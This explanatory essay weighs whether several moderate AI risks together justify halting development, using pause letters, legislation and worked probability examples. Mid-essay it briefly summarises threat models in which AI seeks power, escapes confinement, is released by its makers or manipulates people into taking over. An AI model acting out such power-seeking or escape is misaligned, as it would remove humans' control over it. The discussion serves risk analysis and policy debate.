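# Do Several Moderate AI Risks Together Justify a Halt?

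## What is a cumulative case for halting AI, and who makes one?

A cumulative case for halting AI is an argument that several risks from artificial intelligence together justify stopping its development, even though none of them would on its own. Prominent public calls for a pause began in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, and much of the debate since then has focused on one danger, that humans will lose control of a system far more capable than they are. Someone who makes a cumulative case sets that danger aside and reasons from the others. People may misuse AI, small groups may gain power through it, populations may slowly lose influence to it, and it may do diffuse damage to jobs, minds and public life.

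A halt is an enforced stop, temporary or open-ended, to developing AI systems more capable than today's. Writers often confuse this with rules on how people use existing systems. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that the think tank's proposed pause covered training models larger than GPT-4, but not other AI research or products already on the market. *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?* (Marcus, 2025) instead applied the word "pause" to a limit on use. It argued that language models cannot reliably follow rules, even those of chess, and that perhaps we should pause their widespread rollout in safety-critical domains. One commenter replied that this argument seems to favour developing the technology further, until it can follow rules.

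### The four risks, and the one left out

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as attacking a hospital's computers or making a biological weapon. The AI supplies skill or speed that the attacker lacked. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a survey of bad outcomes, the computer scientist Boaz Barak notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all address such catastrophes in their policies for their most capable models.

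Power concentration means a small group gaining lasting and unchecked control through AI. A government that wants to persecute its opponents needs officials to do it, and officials can leak, blow the whistle or resign. Barak fears AI systems that would do none of these. Anthropic includes a section on power concentration in the written constitution for its Claude models.

In gradual disempowerment, people in general lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them. This can happen without anyone seizing power, because employers who no longer need workers, and states that no longer need soldiers or taxpayers, have less reason to listen to them. The paragraph introducing the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, lists "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" first among its concerns.

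Social harms are diffuse damage to jobs, mental health, privacy, trust or public debate. They are the least dramatic of the four and the most familiar to officials. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced that Florida's governor had directed state agencies to work with the institute on a statewide form for reporting AI harms and a training curriculum for crisis counsellors. The announced work targets dangerous companion apps.

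The cumulative case excludes sudden AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, because anyone who gives it a substantial probability already has sufficient reason to halt without considering the other four risks. This exclusion does not depend on how likely a takeover is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show how this risk alone could give states reason to pause. They model two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant work) or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe in their model, and the result turns mainly on how much harm each state expects from an uncontrolled system, relative to the benefit of winning safely. If both states rate that harm high enough, pausing is in each one's own interest.

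The model does not include unemployment, deepfakes or coups as variables, and its conclusion does not depend on them. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, acknowledges that the room for such a moratorium currently appears limited. It also gives no reason for a halt to readers who think loss of control is improbable, and those are the readers a cumulative case might be built for.

### Three arguments from one list

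Suppose a city engineer closes a bridge that has rusted cables, a cracked deck and a pier undercut by the river. If she thinks each fault is bad enough by itself to justify the closure, her decision is overdetermined. If she instead thinks the city would tolerate the small chance of an accident from any one fault, but should not accept the three chances combined, she is making a cumulative case. The faults may also make each other worse. For example, water running through the cracked deck may be rusting the cables faster, so that the faults together do more damage than she would find by inspecting each separately. Reasoning of this kind is an argument from interaction, and the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Adam Bales have each developed one for AI.

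An argument from interaction can support either of the other two cases. Faster rust might make the cables a sufficient reason to close the bridge, or it might only add to the total risk. The same set of risks cannot support both an overdetermined and a cumulative case, because a risk cannot be both enough and not enough by itself. A critic must refute every ground to defeat an overdetermined case, but refuting one may defeat a cumulative case if the rest are then insufficient.

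The same difference determines when the bridge can reopen. An engineer with an overdetermined case keeps it shut until crews have repaired all three faults, but one with a cumulative case can reopen it once the remaining danger is tolerable, perhaps after a single repair. The conditions writers set for ending a halt are therefore evidence of which argument they are making, and sometimes better evidence than their list of dangers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people also choose conditions for political reasons.

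### The open letter of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Its best-known passage is a series of questions about whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, and to risk losing control of our civilization.

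The drafters assign no weights to these worries and do not say whether worrying about propaganda alone is reason enough to sign. They first conclude that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. They then say that developers should hold off building powerful systems until people can be sure that "their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". This test could fit either a cumulative or an overdetermined case. The requirement about effects seems to call for weighing everything AI does together, as in a cumulative case. The requirement about risks is easier to apply to one risk at a time, and on that reading a single unmanageable risk blocks development, as in an overdetermined case.

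A later statement from the drafters' institute, the Future of Life Institute, counts against the cumulative reading. Critics had asked whether the letter showed a lack of concern for present harms. The institute replied that discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, effects on labour, weaponization and environmental damage were all deeply concerning. It then pointed to separate measures it had supported: a risk framework from the American standards agency NIST, action by the Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI, the European Union's AI Act, and arms control for autonomous weapons. These are close to what the debate calls targeted remedies, which address one risk and leave AI development otherwise free. The institute did not offer the present harms as further reasons for the pause.

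A year later, in *The Pause Letter*, Anthony Aguirre (2024), who heads the institute, gave a different list of the risks behind the letter: misinformation and digital impersonation, automation that condemns millions to economic disempowerment, help for terrorists who want biological or chemical weapons, extreme concentration of power in a few unelected people, and "many more". This list is very close to the four risks of the cumulative case, and it does not name loss of control. But Aguirre calls the risks "massive", so he does not concede that each is too weak alone. Several of the measures he demands also address particular problems: legal liability for harm, cybersecurity standards against misuse, and institutions able to cope with disruption.

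### The superintelligence statement of 2025

Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported the institute's second appeal, a single sentence, on 22 October 2025. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. This is narrower than a halt, because companies could still build systems more capable than today's as long as they stayed below superintelligence.

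The introductory paragraph lists all the harms, from economic obsolescence through lost civil liberties and national security risks to human extinction. The sentence that people sign gives no reason for the ban, only two conditions for lifting it. The text therefore makes none of the three arguments and leaves each signatory to supply one.

Signatories to the call for a prohibition give quite different reasons for it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who wants systems that are incapable of harming people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, cites the chance of human extinction that developers themselves acknowledge, and adds that the proposal is not "even a moratorium in the usual sense". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects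 to AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies". None of them presents his reason as a small contribution to a larger total. The number of signatures on a petition doesn't show whether each signatory has one sufficient reason or several that are insufficient on their own.

### A comment that lists five problems

A reply to Marcus's post *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?* on LessWrong, an online forum, is much more explicit than the post. The commenter, who describes the text as partly adapted from "our research agenda", argues for pausing AI because the world may soon reach a point of no return. This could happen because AI systems take over the work of improving AI faster than humans can follow, or because states come to depend on them. Advanced AI would then bring problems that the world is not ready for. The commenter names five: misalignment (AI systems with aims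 their makers did not intend), war and geopolitical destabilization, catastrophic misuse, permanent authoritarianism, and gradual disempowerment.

The commenter then writes that "any of these would be reasonable grounds for pausing", which makes the case overdetermined. The condition for ending the pause fits this classification, since the pause would last "until we can deal with them", meaning the problems on the list.

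A defender of the cumulative case cannot just reuse this list without the takeover item, because the commenter presents each problem in a severe form. Gradual disempowerment, for instance, ends with humans having no effective control. A reader who expects much milder harm has rejected the commenter's premise that any one problem is enough, and the commenter does not argue that milder versions would add up. The five grounds are also not fully independent, because they all rest on the opening claim about a point of no return.

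### The data-center moratorium

American legislators have come closer to arguing that several moderate harms together justify a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on 25 March 2026. It would stop the construction of new data centers until a law protects the public from the dangers of AI. Sanders's office presented it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

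The proposed moratorium on AI data centers rests on a mix of concerns. Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC introduce bill seeking moratorium on AI data centers* describes a framework that would require AI to meet standards of safety and effectiveness, protect workers from displacement, and avoid raising electricity costs or harming local communities and the environment. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, she also cited government surveillance and sexually explicit deepfakes, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

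The sponsors of the moratorium bill list several harms from AI but do not argue that the harms together justify a halt. The bill could be read that way, since probably nobody thinks higher electricity costs alone justify stopping AI. But the sponsors do not compare the harms to the downsides of a moratorium, and their condition for ending it does not fit a cumulative case. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the clause, under which the moratorium lasts until Congress passes comprehensive legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people" and expressly ends the moratorium. A law that dealt with half the harms and reduced the rest to a tolerable level would apparently not meet this condition. Legislators have ordinary reasons to write such a clause, such as keeping a broad group of supporters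 together, so it is weak evidence of a philosophical position.

The bill also falls short of a halt, because developers could keep training more capable systems in their existing data centers, although a shortage of computing power would presumably slow them. Some of the harms come from the buildings themselves and would affect neighbours whatever the computers were used for. The Associated Press, in a report published by PBS as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), considered the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

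### A list without a halt

Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI but writes in his own name, imagines that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly and works back to how it might have happened. He describes five families of scenarios. Four are specific: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, concentration of power among a few people, and a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian countries. He calls the fifth the "hot mess", in which many small factors combine and nobody can point to one event or cause. He guesses that if AI does turn out badly, it will probably be in this way.

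That is a cumulative claim about harm, yet Barak does not call for a halt. His position is consistent because he thinks the risks justify conflicting policies. He sees misuse as a reason for tighter control over who may use the best models, but concentrated power as a reason to spread them widely. He wants restrictions limited to specific, measurable risks, and he worries about measures that reduce competition or reserve advanced AI for a few. In response to the geopolitical scenario, he asks for more American and allied computing power, energy and talent, which is close to the opposite of a halt.

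So an argument from accumulated harm also needs the premise that a halt would reduce most of the listed harms without making the others much worse. Barak's survey lacks that premise, so someone could accept every scenario in it and still oppose a halt.

### The nearest thing to the strict version

Few authors make the strict cumulative case, in which no single risk justifies a halt but the total does. None of the texts above makes it. The closest is an essay, *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, about the problems that would remain even if developers learned to make AI systems pursue the intended aims. These problems include misuse, gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment, AI-enabled coups, the welfare of animals and of AI systems, and moral error.

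This argument is cumulative because it depends on the number of problems. The essayist concedes that if AI-enabled totalitarianism were the only obstacle left, working on it directly might be better than campaigning for a pause. But there are many obstacles, so a pause, though hard to achieve, looks easier than solving them all in a short time.

The essayist's case is cumulative only in its choice of remedy. The essayist considers every problem on the list existential, meaning it could permanently destroy most of the future's potential, so leaving even one unsolved could be catastrophic. Someone who thinks the harms are moderate would need a separate argument about how severe they are in total. The essayist cannot confidently say that advocating a pause is the best thing to do. *We won’t solve non-alignment problems by doing research* also ends with doubts about whether a pause is achievable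 or would help, and with deeper doubts about the other answers.

One reader of the essay on post-alignment problems was puzzled that the people who discuss such problems and the people who support a pause are mostly different people. The essayist had similarly noticed that research agendas on these topics rarely propose slowing AI development, and don't argue against it either. If they are right about this split, it helps to explain why the strict version of the cumulative case is so hard to find in writing. Its defenders would have to construct it by arguing that each harm alone is less bad than a halt, but that the harms together are worse.

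## How can risks too small on their own add up to a reason to halt?

Small risks add up because avoiding disaster means avoiding all of them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that misuse, power concentration, gradual disempowerment and social harms each have a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. For simplicity, assume the four catastrophes would be equally bad. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so one catastrophe wouldn't change the chance of the others.

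If four independent risks each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding the first is 95%. The chance of avoiding the first two is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the chance of avoiding all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%. That leaves about an 18.5% chance of at least one catastrophe. For independent risks with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where Π means multiplying all the terms together.

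Simply adding the risks would have given 20%, which is 1.5 points too high because addition counts a future with two catastrophes twice. The error hardly matters when the risks are this small, but four independent 50% risks would add up to an impossible 200%, whereas the formula gives about 94%.

If the risks are not independent, the four probabilities give only a range for the chance of at least one catastrophe. That chance is at least as high as the largest single risk, because that catastrophe would be enough by itself. It is at most the sum of the risks (or 100%, if the sum is greater), because the sum counts every disastrous future at least once. In the example, the chance is 20% if no two of the catastrophes can happen together, and 5% if they only happen together. Where the real chance of an AI catastrophe falls within such limits depends on how much the risks overlap.

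### What the halt gets credit for

Only the part of the 18.5% risk that a halt would remove can be weighed against its downsides. Criminals could still misuse existing systems, some developers might evade enforcement, and some dangers would return once the halt ended. Suppose a halt would halve each of the four risks, to 2.5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then fall to 9.6%, a reduction of 8.9 percentage points.

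The halt also has downsides, such as delayed medical discoveries, slower growth and the policing needed to enforce it. Suppose people who understood these downsides would consider them exactly as bad as 6 extra percentage points of catastrophe risk. The table shows how much the halt lowers the total risk if it halves only some of the risks and leaves the others at 5%.

| Risks halved | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Points saved | Points saved minus cost of 6 |
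|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 0 | −6.0 |
| One | 16.4% | 2.1 | −3.9 |
| Two | 14.2% | 4.3 | −1.7 |
| Three | 11.9% | 6.6 | +0.6 |
| Four | 9.6% | 8.9 | +2.9 |

No single risk justifies this halt. Halving misuse alone saves 2.1 points, and even eliminating it would save only 4.3, less than the 6 points society loses by halting. Halving all four risks does justify the halt, because society loses those 6 points only once, however many risks the halt reduces. If each risk needed its own halt with the same loss, the four halts would lose 24 points in total, and none would be worthwhile.

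The result depends heavily on how well the halt works. A halt that cut each risk by a quarter instead of a half would lower the combined risk by 4.4 percentage points from the same 18.5%, too little to outweigh its downsides. It has to cut each risk by slightly more than a third for its benefits to match its downsides. Someone who believes in all four dangers can therefore still reject the halt if they doubt it would reduce them much.

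A halt could also make one of the risks worse, through the kind of conflict between remedies that Barak describes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Suppose that the halt halves the other three risks but doubles the risk from power concentration to 10%, because the agency that enforces it ends up with the only advanced systems. The halt then reduces the total risk by 2.0 percentage points instead of 8.9, which is less than if it halved one risk and left the others unchanged.

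### Chains and lists

Any one of the four risks in the example is enough for disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, calls this a disjunctive model. Other arguments about AI use what it calls a conjunctive model, in which disaster requires every condition to hold. Disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition in a disjunctive model, but no more likely than the least likely condition in a conjunctive one.

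The best-known conjunctive argument concerns AI takeover, which the cumulative case leaves out, but it shows clearly how a chain works. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises about the world by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
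3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power with very damaging results, costing perhaps more than a trillion dollars.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimates how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the estimates, so the premises don't need to be independent. His result was about 5% in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Slightly higher estimates at every step can double the result, since six premises at 61% each give about 5% and six at 68% give about 10%. The figure also covers only one danger, and Carlsmith notes that there are many other ways to worry about AI.

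Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group focused on AI risk, reverses the structure in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted as So8res (2022). He lists things that must all go right for humanity to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. A leading developer needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The developer's managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, and its staff must not leak the technology. Failure at any of these points is enough for ruin, and Soares puts the chance of ruin above 90%.

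Soares concedes that the requirements are correlated, since a civilization competent enough to meet one of them is more likely to meet the rest. Three requirements with an even chance each would all hold in 12.5% of cases if they were independent, but in 50% if they always held or failed together. He accepts that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances, but says he sees little sign of the necessary competence. A commenter called titotal points out that the post assumes, without argument, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If that is uncertain, ruin requires both a failure on the list and a rogue AI that can defeat humanity.

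Soares's argument does little to support a cumulative case based on the other risks. He leaves misuse out of his estimate because he thinks that if humanity cleared all the hurdles on his list, the remaining risks would be "much more moderate and tractable". He also uses a disjunctive argument to try to show that disaster is likely, whereas in the running example the chance of disaster is less than one in five and a halt is still worthwhile.

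Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, lists routes to disaster for another reason. Much of the discussion had focused on one story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala agrees with critics that this story contains many specific details, so he looks for alternatives to each one. The AI might escape, but its makers might also release it for profit, from ethical conviction or in desperation, or keep it officially confined while following all its advice. It does not have to be superintelligent if it is good enough at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people.

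Each of Sotala's complete scenarios is still a chain, because it combines one answer to each question, and the scenarios together form the list. A critic who shows that developers can prevent an AI from escaping rules out some scenarios, but not those in which developers let it out. Sotala's "gradual takeover" scenario closely resembles gradual disempowerment, with companies and governments handing over functions to AI systems because it is profitable, until the systems make all the decisions.

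Most realistic models combine lists and chains. In the EA Forum entry's example, a disaster happens if conditions C1 and C2 both hold, or if C3 does. Engineers draw such combinations as fault trees. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes Barrett and Baum's proposal to use fault trees for AI, combining the ways a system can fail with failures of the protections around it. A single link in a chain may also contain a list. According to MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), AI has many possible advantages over humans in science and engineering, such as speed and mathematical ability, and any one of several would be enough for it to outperform us quickly.

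Misuse is a good example of a mixed structure. Imagine 500 people who each want to start a pandemic. Each of them needs an AI system that will help, the right materials, a method that works, and the luck to go unnoticed. If the chance is one in ten at each step, given success at the steps before, one person succeeds with a probability of 1 in 10,000. But the chance that at least one of the 500 succeeds, if their attempts are independent, is 4.9%, close to the 5% in the running example. (These figures are fictional too.)

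A halt could therefore halve a risk without affecting most of its causes. If it made each person half as likely to find a sufficiently capable AI system, each person's chance of success would halve, and the 4.9% risk would fall to about 2.5%. Making each person half as likely to obtain the materials would achieve the same reduction, so critics of a halt ask whether a targeted remedy would have fewer drawbacks.

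We can infer little about a risk's size from whether it is conjunctive or disjunctive. A disaster that requires ten steps, each 99% likely given the earlier ones, is still about 90% likely, while one with ten independent routes at 0.1% each is only about 1% likely. An analyst can also divide one step into three, or merge three routes into one, without changing the risk. These choices can bias estimates, as in the multiple-stage fallacy, where someone splits a claim into many steps and underestimates the probability of each. But disagreement about the size of a risk is ultimately about the individual probabilities and how they depend on one another.

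### Ten leaky buckets

The term "cumulative case" is most familiar from arguments for the existence of God. RE:quest's *Cumulative Case Apologetics* (2020), a teaching sheet for religious education, describes believers who combine historical, personal, philosophical and other evidence. The combined evidence is supposed to offer far more support than any single piece does.

The philosopher Antony Flew, a prominent atheist for most of his career, objected that ten leaky buckets hold no more water than one. Richard Koffarnus, a Christian writer, summarizes the objection as the claim that several ineffective arguments cannot combine into a good one. If this is right and applies to AI, a person with four inadequate reasons for a halt has no stronger case than a person with one.

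The philosophers Basil Mitchell and Richard Swinburne developed the best-known defences of cumulative reasoning about religion. In *The Justification of Religious Belief*, Mitchell compared religious belief with belief about the historical past. A historian who claims that a king planned a war years in advance may have no document that proves it. She has letters, tax records and troop movements, each with an innocent explanation, and she argues that her account explains them all together better than rival accounts do. On this view, it is a mistake to discard a piece of evidence because it doesn't prove the conclusion on its own.

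Swinburne expressed the same idea in terms of probability. According to exapologist's *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For Theism* (2007), Swinburne calls an argument good C-inductive if it raises the probability of its conclusion, and good P-inductive if it makes the conclusion more probable than not. Several good C-inductive arguments may together form a good P-inductive one. Czobel describes Swinburne's method as placing arguments on top of one another, so that the first supports the second, both support the third, and so on. The last argument added can be decisive. According to *Religious Experience and the existence of God* (2024), Swinburne gives religious experience this role, since adding it is supposed to make the whole set P-inductive.

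An essay on the Christian website Leadership University describes a detective who finds John's fingerprints on a burgled safe, discovers a lot of money hidden in his house, and learns that someone saw him near the scene. Suppose the odds of John's guilt were 1 to 100 before the investigation, and each clue is ten times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The first clue changes the odds to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. The second makes guilt and innocence equally likely. After the third, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of guilt, a probability of about 91%. No single clue would have come close to convicting John, but the three together make a strong case, provided they are independent.

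So the objection depends on what counts as a leak. A post for the Emerging Scholars Network (2015) describes presenting a cumulative case for Christianity to a former pastor, who replied with the leaky buckets. The post admits that none of the arguments is a proof. If falling short of proof is a leak, John's fingerprints are a leaky bucket too, and Flew's comparison fails. But some arguments give their conclusion no support at all, for instance because they rest on a forged document. Flew is right about those, because ten of them together still give no support.

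Some arguments that their defenders call cumulative are really chains. Law (2017), in *a cumulative case for existence of god*, contrasts the evidence against a murder suspect with a theist's argument that existence must originate in a necessary being, followed by further claims about that being. If the suspect's confession to a cellmate turns out to be fake, the rest of the evidence may still convict him. If the theist's first step fails, the later steps fail too, because they assume the being it was meant to establish. The case for a halt in the running example is like the murder case. If a critic showed that one of the four risks did not exist, halving the other three would still save 6.9 points, which is enough to justify the halt. The case would fail if two of the risks did not exist, because the saving would then be only 4.8 points.

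The blogger exapologist thinks no single argument makes God's existence more probable than not, but accepts that several together might. He objects to "gerrymandering" the evidence, because a fair total must also include the evidence against. Similarly, a list of AI harms leaves out the vaccines, safety research and cheaper energy that more capable systems might bring. The running example counts the loss of these benefits only in the 6 points it assigns to the downside of halting. If whoever listed the harms set that figure too low, adding more harms would not correct the mistake.

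### Does an uncertain harm leak?

The debate about God concerns what to believe. Flew (1972), in *The Presumption of Atheism*, placed the burden of proof on the theist, and *A Reply to Flew's "The Presumption of Atheism"* (1972) likens this to an English prosecutor's burden of establishing guilt. A jury that thinks a defendant is 40% likely to be guilty must acquit him. But a mayor who thinks a dam is 40% likely to burst tonight should probably evacuate the valley, and she might be right to do so even if the chance were 4%.

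The decision to halt depends on expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by how bad it would be. For several harms, the expected total is the sum of these products, Σ pᵢhᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each harm and hᵢ is its size. Uncertainty about a harm reduces its weight in this sum but doesn't remove it. Carrying water to a fire might be a better comparison than storing it, since ten leaky buckets that each arrive half full deliver five buckets of water.

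Expected harms can be added even if the risks are not independent, as long as the harms do not make one another worse or better when they occur together. The sum counts a second catastrophe as further harm, whereas the formula for the probability of at least one catastrophe counts only the first. If each catastrophe in the running example would do its full damage regardless of the others, the halt would reduce the expected number of catastrophes from 0.20 to 0.10, a benefit of 10 points instead of 8.9. The sum suits harms that the same person can suffer together, such as losing a job and losing privacy. The other formula is more appropriate for extinction, which can only happen once.

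The leaky-buckets objection therefore does not work against adding up expected harms. The risk of an AI-enabled coup can still count towards the total even if nobody has proved that one will happen. A relevant objection would be that the probability of a coup is much lower than 5%, or that a halt would barely reduce it.

A burden of proof can still raise the threshold for a halt. Many people think that anyone who wants to stop others from building something should have to show more than a marginal benefit. If the benefit of a halt had to be at least one and a half times the harm it causes, it would need to be 9 points, and the 8.9 points in the example would fall just short. Setting that threshold requires a judgement about liberty and the reliability of governments, which estimates of AI risk can't settle.

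Flew's objection also regains some force when the probabilities themselves are poorly supported. Suppose a sceptic thinks each of the four arguments has only a one-in-five chance of being sound, that a sound argument means a 5% risk and an unsound one no risk, and that his doubts about the four are unrelated. He should then count each risk as 1%, and halving all four would reduce the combined risk by only 2.0 percentage points, far too little to justify the halt. Much smaller doubts would also defeat the case for a halt if they applied to every risk. If the same pessimistic forecaster had produced all four estimates, and each risk was really 3% instead of 5%, the halt would reduce the combined risk by 5.6 points, which would no longer be enough to justify it.

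## When does a list of risks count the same harm twice?

A list of risks counts the same harm twice when the same future appears under two of its entries. The 18.5% total in the running example is calculated as if misuse, power concentration, gradual disempowerment and social harms were four separate dangers. If two of them are partly the same danger, the total is too high, and so is the apparent benefit of a halt. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI's harms could make one another worse, and warns in a footnote that anyone who divides harm among several factors must take care not to double-count. He does not explain how to avoid double-counting, which depends on how the two entries are related.

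### One outcome under two names

Adding the estimated risk of power concentration to that of gradual disempowerment can count some futures twice. In one such future, five companies own the AI systems that do most of the world's work, and governments depend on these companies for revenue, so elections no longer change much. Someone estimating the risk of power concentration would include this future because a small group has gained lasting, unchecked control. Someone estimating the risk of gradual disempowerment would also include it, because most people have lost their influence without a coup.

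Power concentration and gradual disempowerment are still different ideas. Bales treats extreme power concentration and what he calls systemic control loss as separate routes to catastrophe. In the first, an elite uses AI to stay in charge, while in the second, companies and states hand their decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind their competitors, until no human is in charge. But he also suggests that concentrated power could mean fewer people benefit from an economy run by AI, and that elites who do benefit would have little reason to intervene. Many futures might therefore have features of both.

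Disinformation can also be counted twice. A list could classify a hostile government's fake news campaign as misuse because of who ran it, or as a social harm because of its effect on public debate.

### A means beside its end

Suppose a general uses AI to break into his parliament's communications during a coup. A list with separate entries for cyberattacks and AI-enabled coups could count the resulting harm under both. Bales describes other tools that could serve the same purpose, such as surveillance that strengthens autocrats and disinformation that makes it harder for institutions to stop them.

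Some philosophers distinguish load-bearing reasons, which have weight of their own, from derivative reasons, which matter only because of a load-bearing one. Suppose an injection contains two vaccines against the same disease, and either would fully protect Bill. Each vaccine is a reason to give him the injection, but together they are no stronger a reason than one alone, because both matter only for preventing Bill from getting that disease. If the second vaccine protected him against a different disease, or protected his brother, it would strengthen the case for the injection.

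In the coup example, the loss of democracy is the harm to count, and the attack on parliament's communications matters only because it helps cause that loss. Cyberattacks should still stay on the list, because criminals can use the same skills to shut down hospitals, and an estimate of the harm from coups doesn't include the patients who die. A capability that serves two harmful ends can belong under both, so the entry should be divided. Attacks that matter only because they help a coup should count under coups, and the rest should count under misuse.

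It is controversial whether reasons add up the way weights do. *A dilemma for reasons additivity* argues that this influential model is flawed and that no plausible modification would fix it. The objection applies less to the running example than to a verbal list of reasons, because the example first combines the probabilities of catastrophe and only then compares the result with the downsides of a halt.

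### One cause listed as several risks

Developers who fear coming second may test their systems less and release them sooner. A list might include this as three risks: corner-cutting on safety, premature release and an arms race between countries. All three could describe the same competition. A list might also include racing separately from the catastrophes it leads to. In the running example, adding racing as a fifth risk of 5% would raise the apparent total from 18.5% to 22.6%, and the apparent benefit of the halt from 8.9 to 10.7 percentage points. If racing causes harm only through the four risks already on the list, both increases are due to double counting.

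In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term potential, the philosopher Toby Ord puts such causes in a separate category called risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely without being direct threats themselves. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a contest for criticism of influential texts, praises him for including them. One of his examples is war between great powers, which he thinks could contribute as much existential risk as all natural risks combined. This lets us compare the importance of war with that of asteroids. But if war makes a man-made pandemic more likely, adding the whole contribution of war to the whole risk of such pandemics would count some pandemics twice.

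Risks with a common cause can still be separate harms. Suppose there is an even chance of a race between developers. In a race, each of the four risks has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, independently of the others. Without a race, none of them does. Each risk is still 5% overall. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 17.2%, and a halt that halved each risk would reduce that chance by 7.9 percentage points. This is only one point less than if the risks had no common cause, because the race can lead to four different catastrophes and they seldom coincide.

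### One risk cut into pieces

Bales points out that we could divide the harm from disinformation by the day it was spread, counting Monday's harm separately from Tuesday's. He rejects this division because it fails his standard for treating harms as separate, being neither natural nor useful.

Splitting one risk into several does not change the total if the analyst splits the probability too. Seven independent risks of 0.73%, one for each day of the week, combine to about 5%. But the total will be wrong if she estimates each piece afresh. If she assigns 2% to each day because that sounds suitably modest, the combined risk is 13.2%.

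A list of AI harms could easily have separate entries for phishing emails, cloned voices, fake videos and fraudulent chatbots. These are different techniques, and a police force might need to treat them separately. But they could also be four ways of stealing the same pensioner's savings, which she can lose only once. How finely to divide the harms depends on the list's purpose, so two careful people can make lists of very different lengths about the same danger. The number of entries is therefore poor evidence of how great the danger is.

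### Subtracting the overlap

The standard correction for overlapping risks is the inclusion-exclusion formula. For two risks A and B, it is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The subtraction corrects for futures that simple addition counts twice. With more than two risks, we add the individual probabilities, subtract the overlap of every pair, add back the overlap of every three, subtract the overlap of every four, and so on. In the original example, this gives 20% − 1.5% + 0.05%, minus a four-way overlap too small to matter, or about 18.5%, as before.

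Because the original example treats the risks as independent, power concentration and disempowerment coincide in only 0.25% of futures. Suppose instead that 3 of the 5 percentage points for disempowerment come from scenarios that also count as power concentration, like the future with the five companies. The chance of at least one of the two is then 5% + 5% − 3%, or 7%. If misuse and social harms are still independent of this pair and of each other, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.93, or 16.1%. A halt that halved each risk would reduce this to 8.3%, a drop of 7.8 points, which is still more than the halt's downside of 6 points.

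The table shows what happens with more overlap. "The same" means that two entries describe exactly the same scenarios.

| How the four entries overlap | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Points saved by the halt | Points saved minus cost of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent risks | 18.5% | 8.9 | +2.9 |
| 3 of disempowerment's 5 points are power concentration | 16.1% | 7.8 | +1.8 |
| Disempowerment and power concentration are the same | 14.3% | 6.9 | +0.9 |
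| Those two are the same, and so are misuse and social harms | 9.8% | 4.8 | −1.2 |
| All four are the same | 5.0% | 2.5 | −3.5 |

The case for a halt still holds if one of the four entries is a complete duplicate, but not if two are. A critic who shows that disempowerment and power concentration overlap has therefore found a real mistake, but that mistake alone does not defeat the case.

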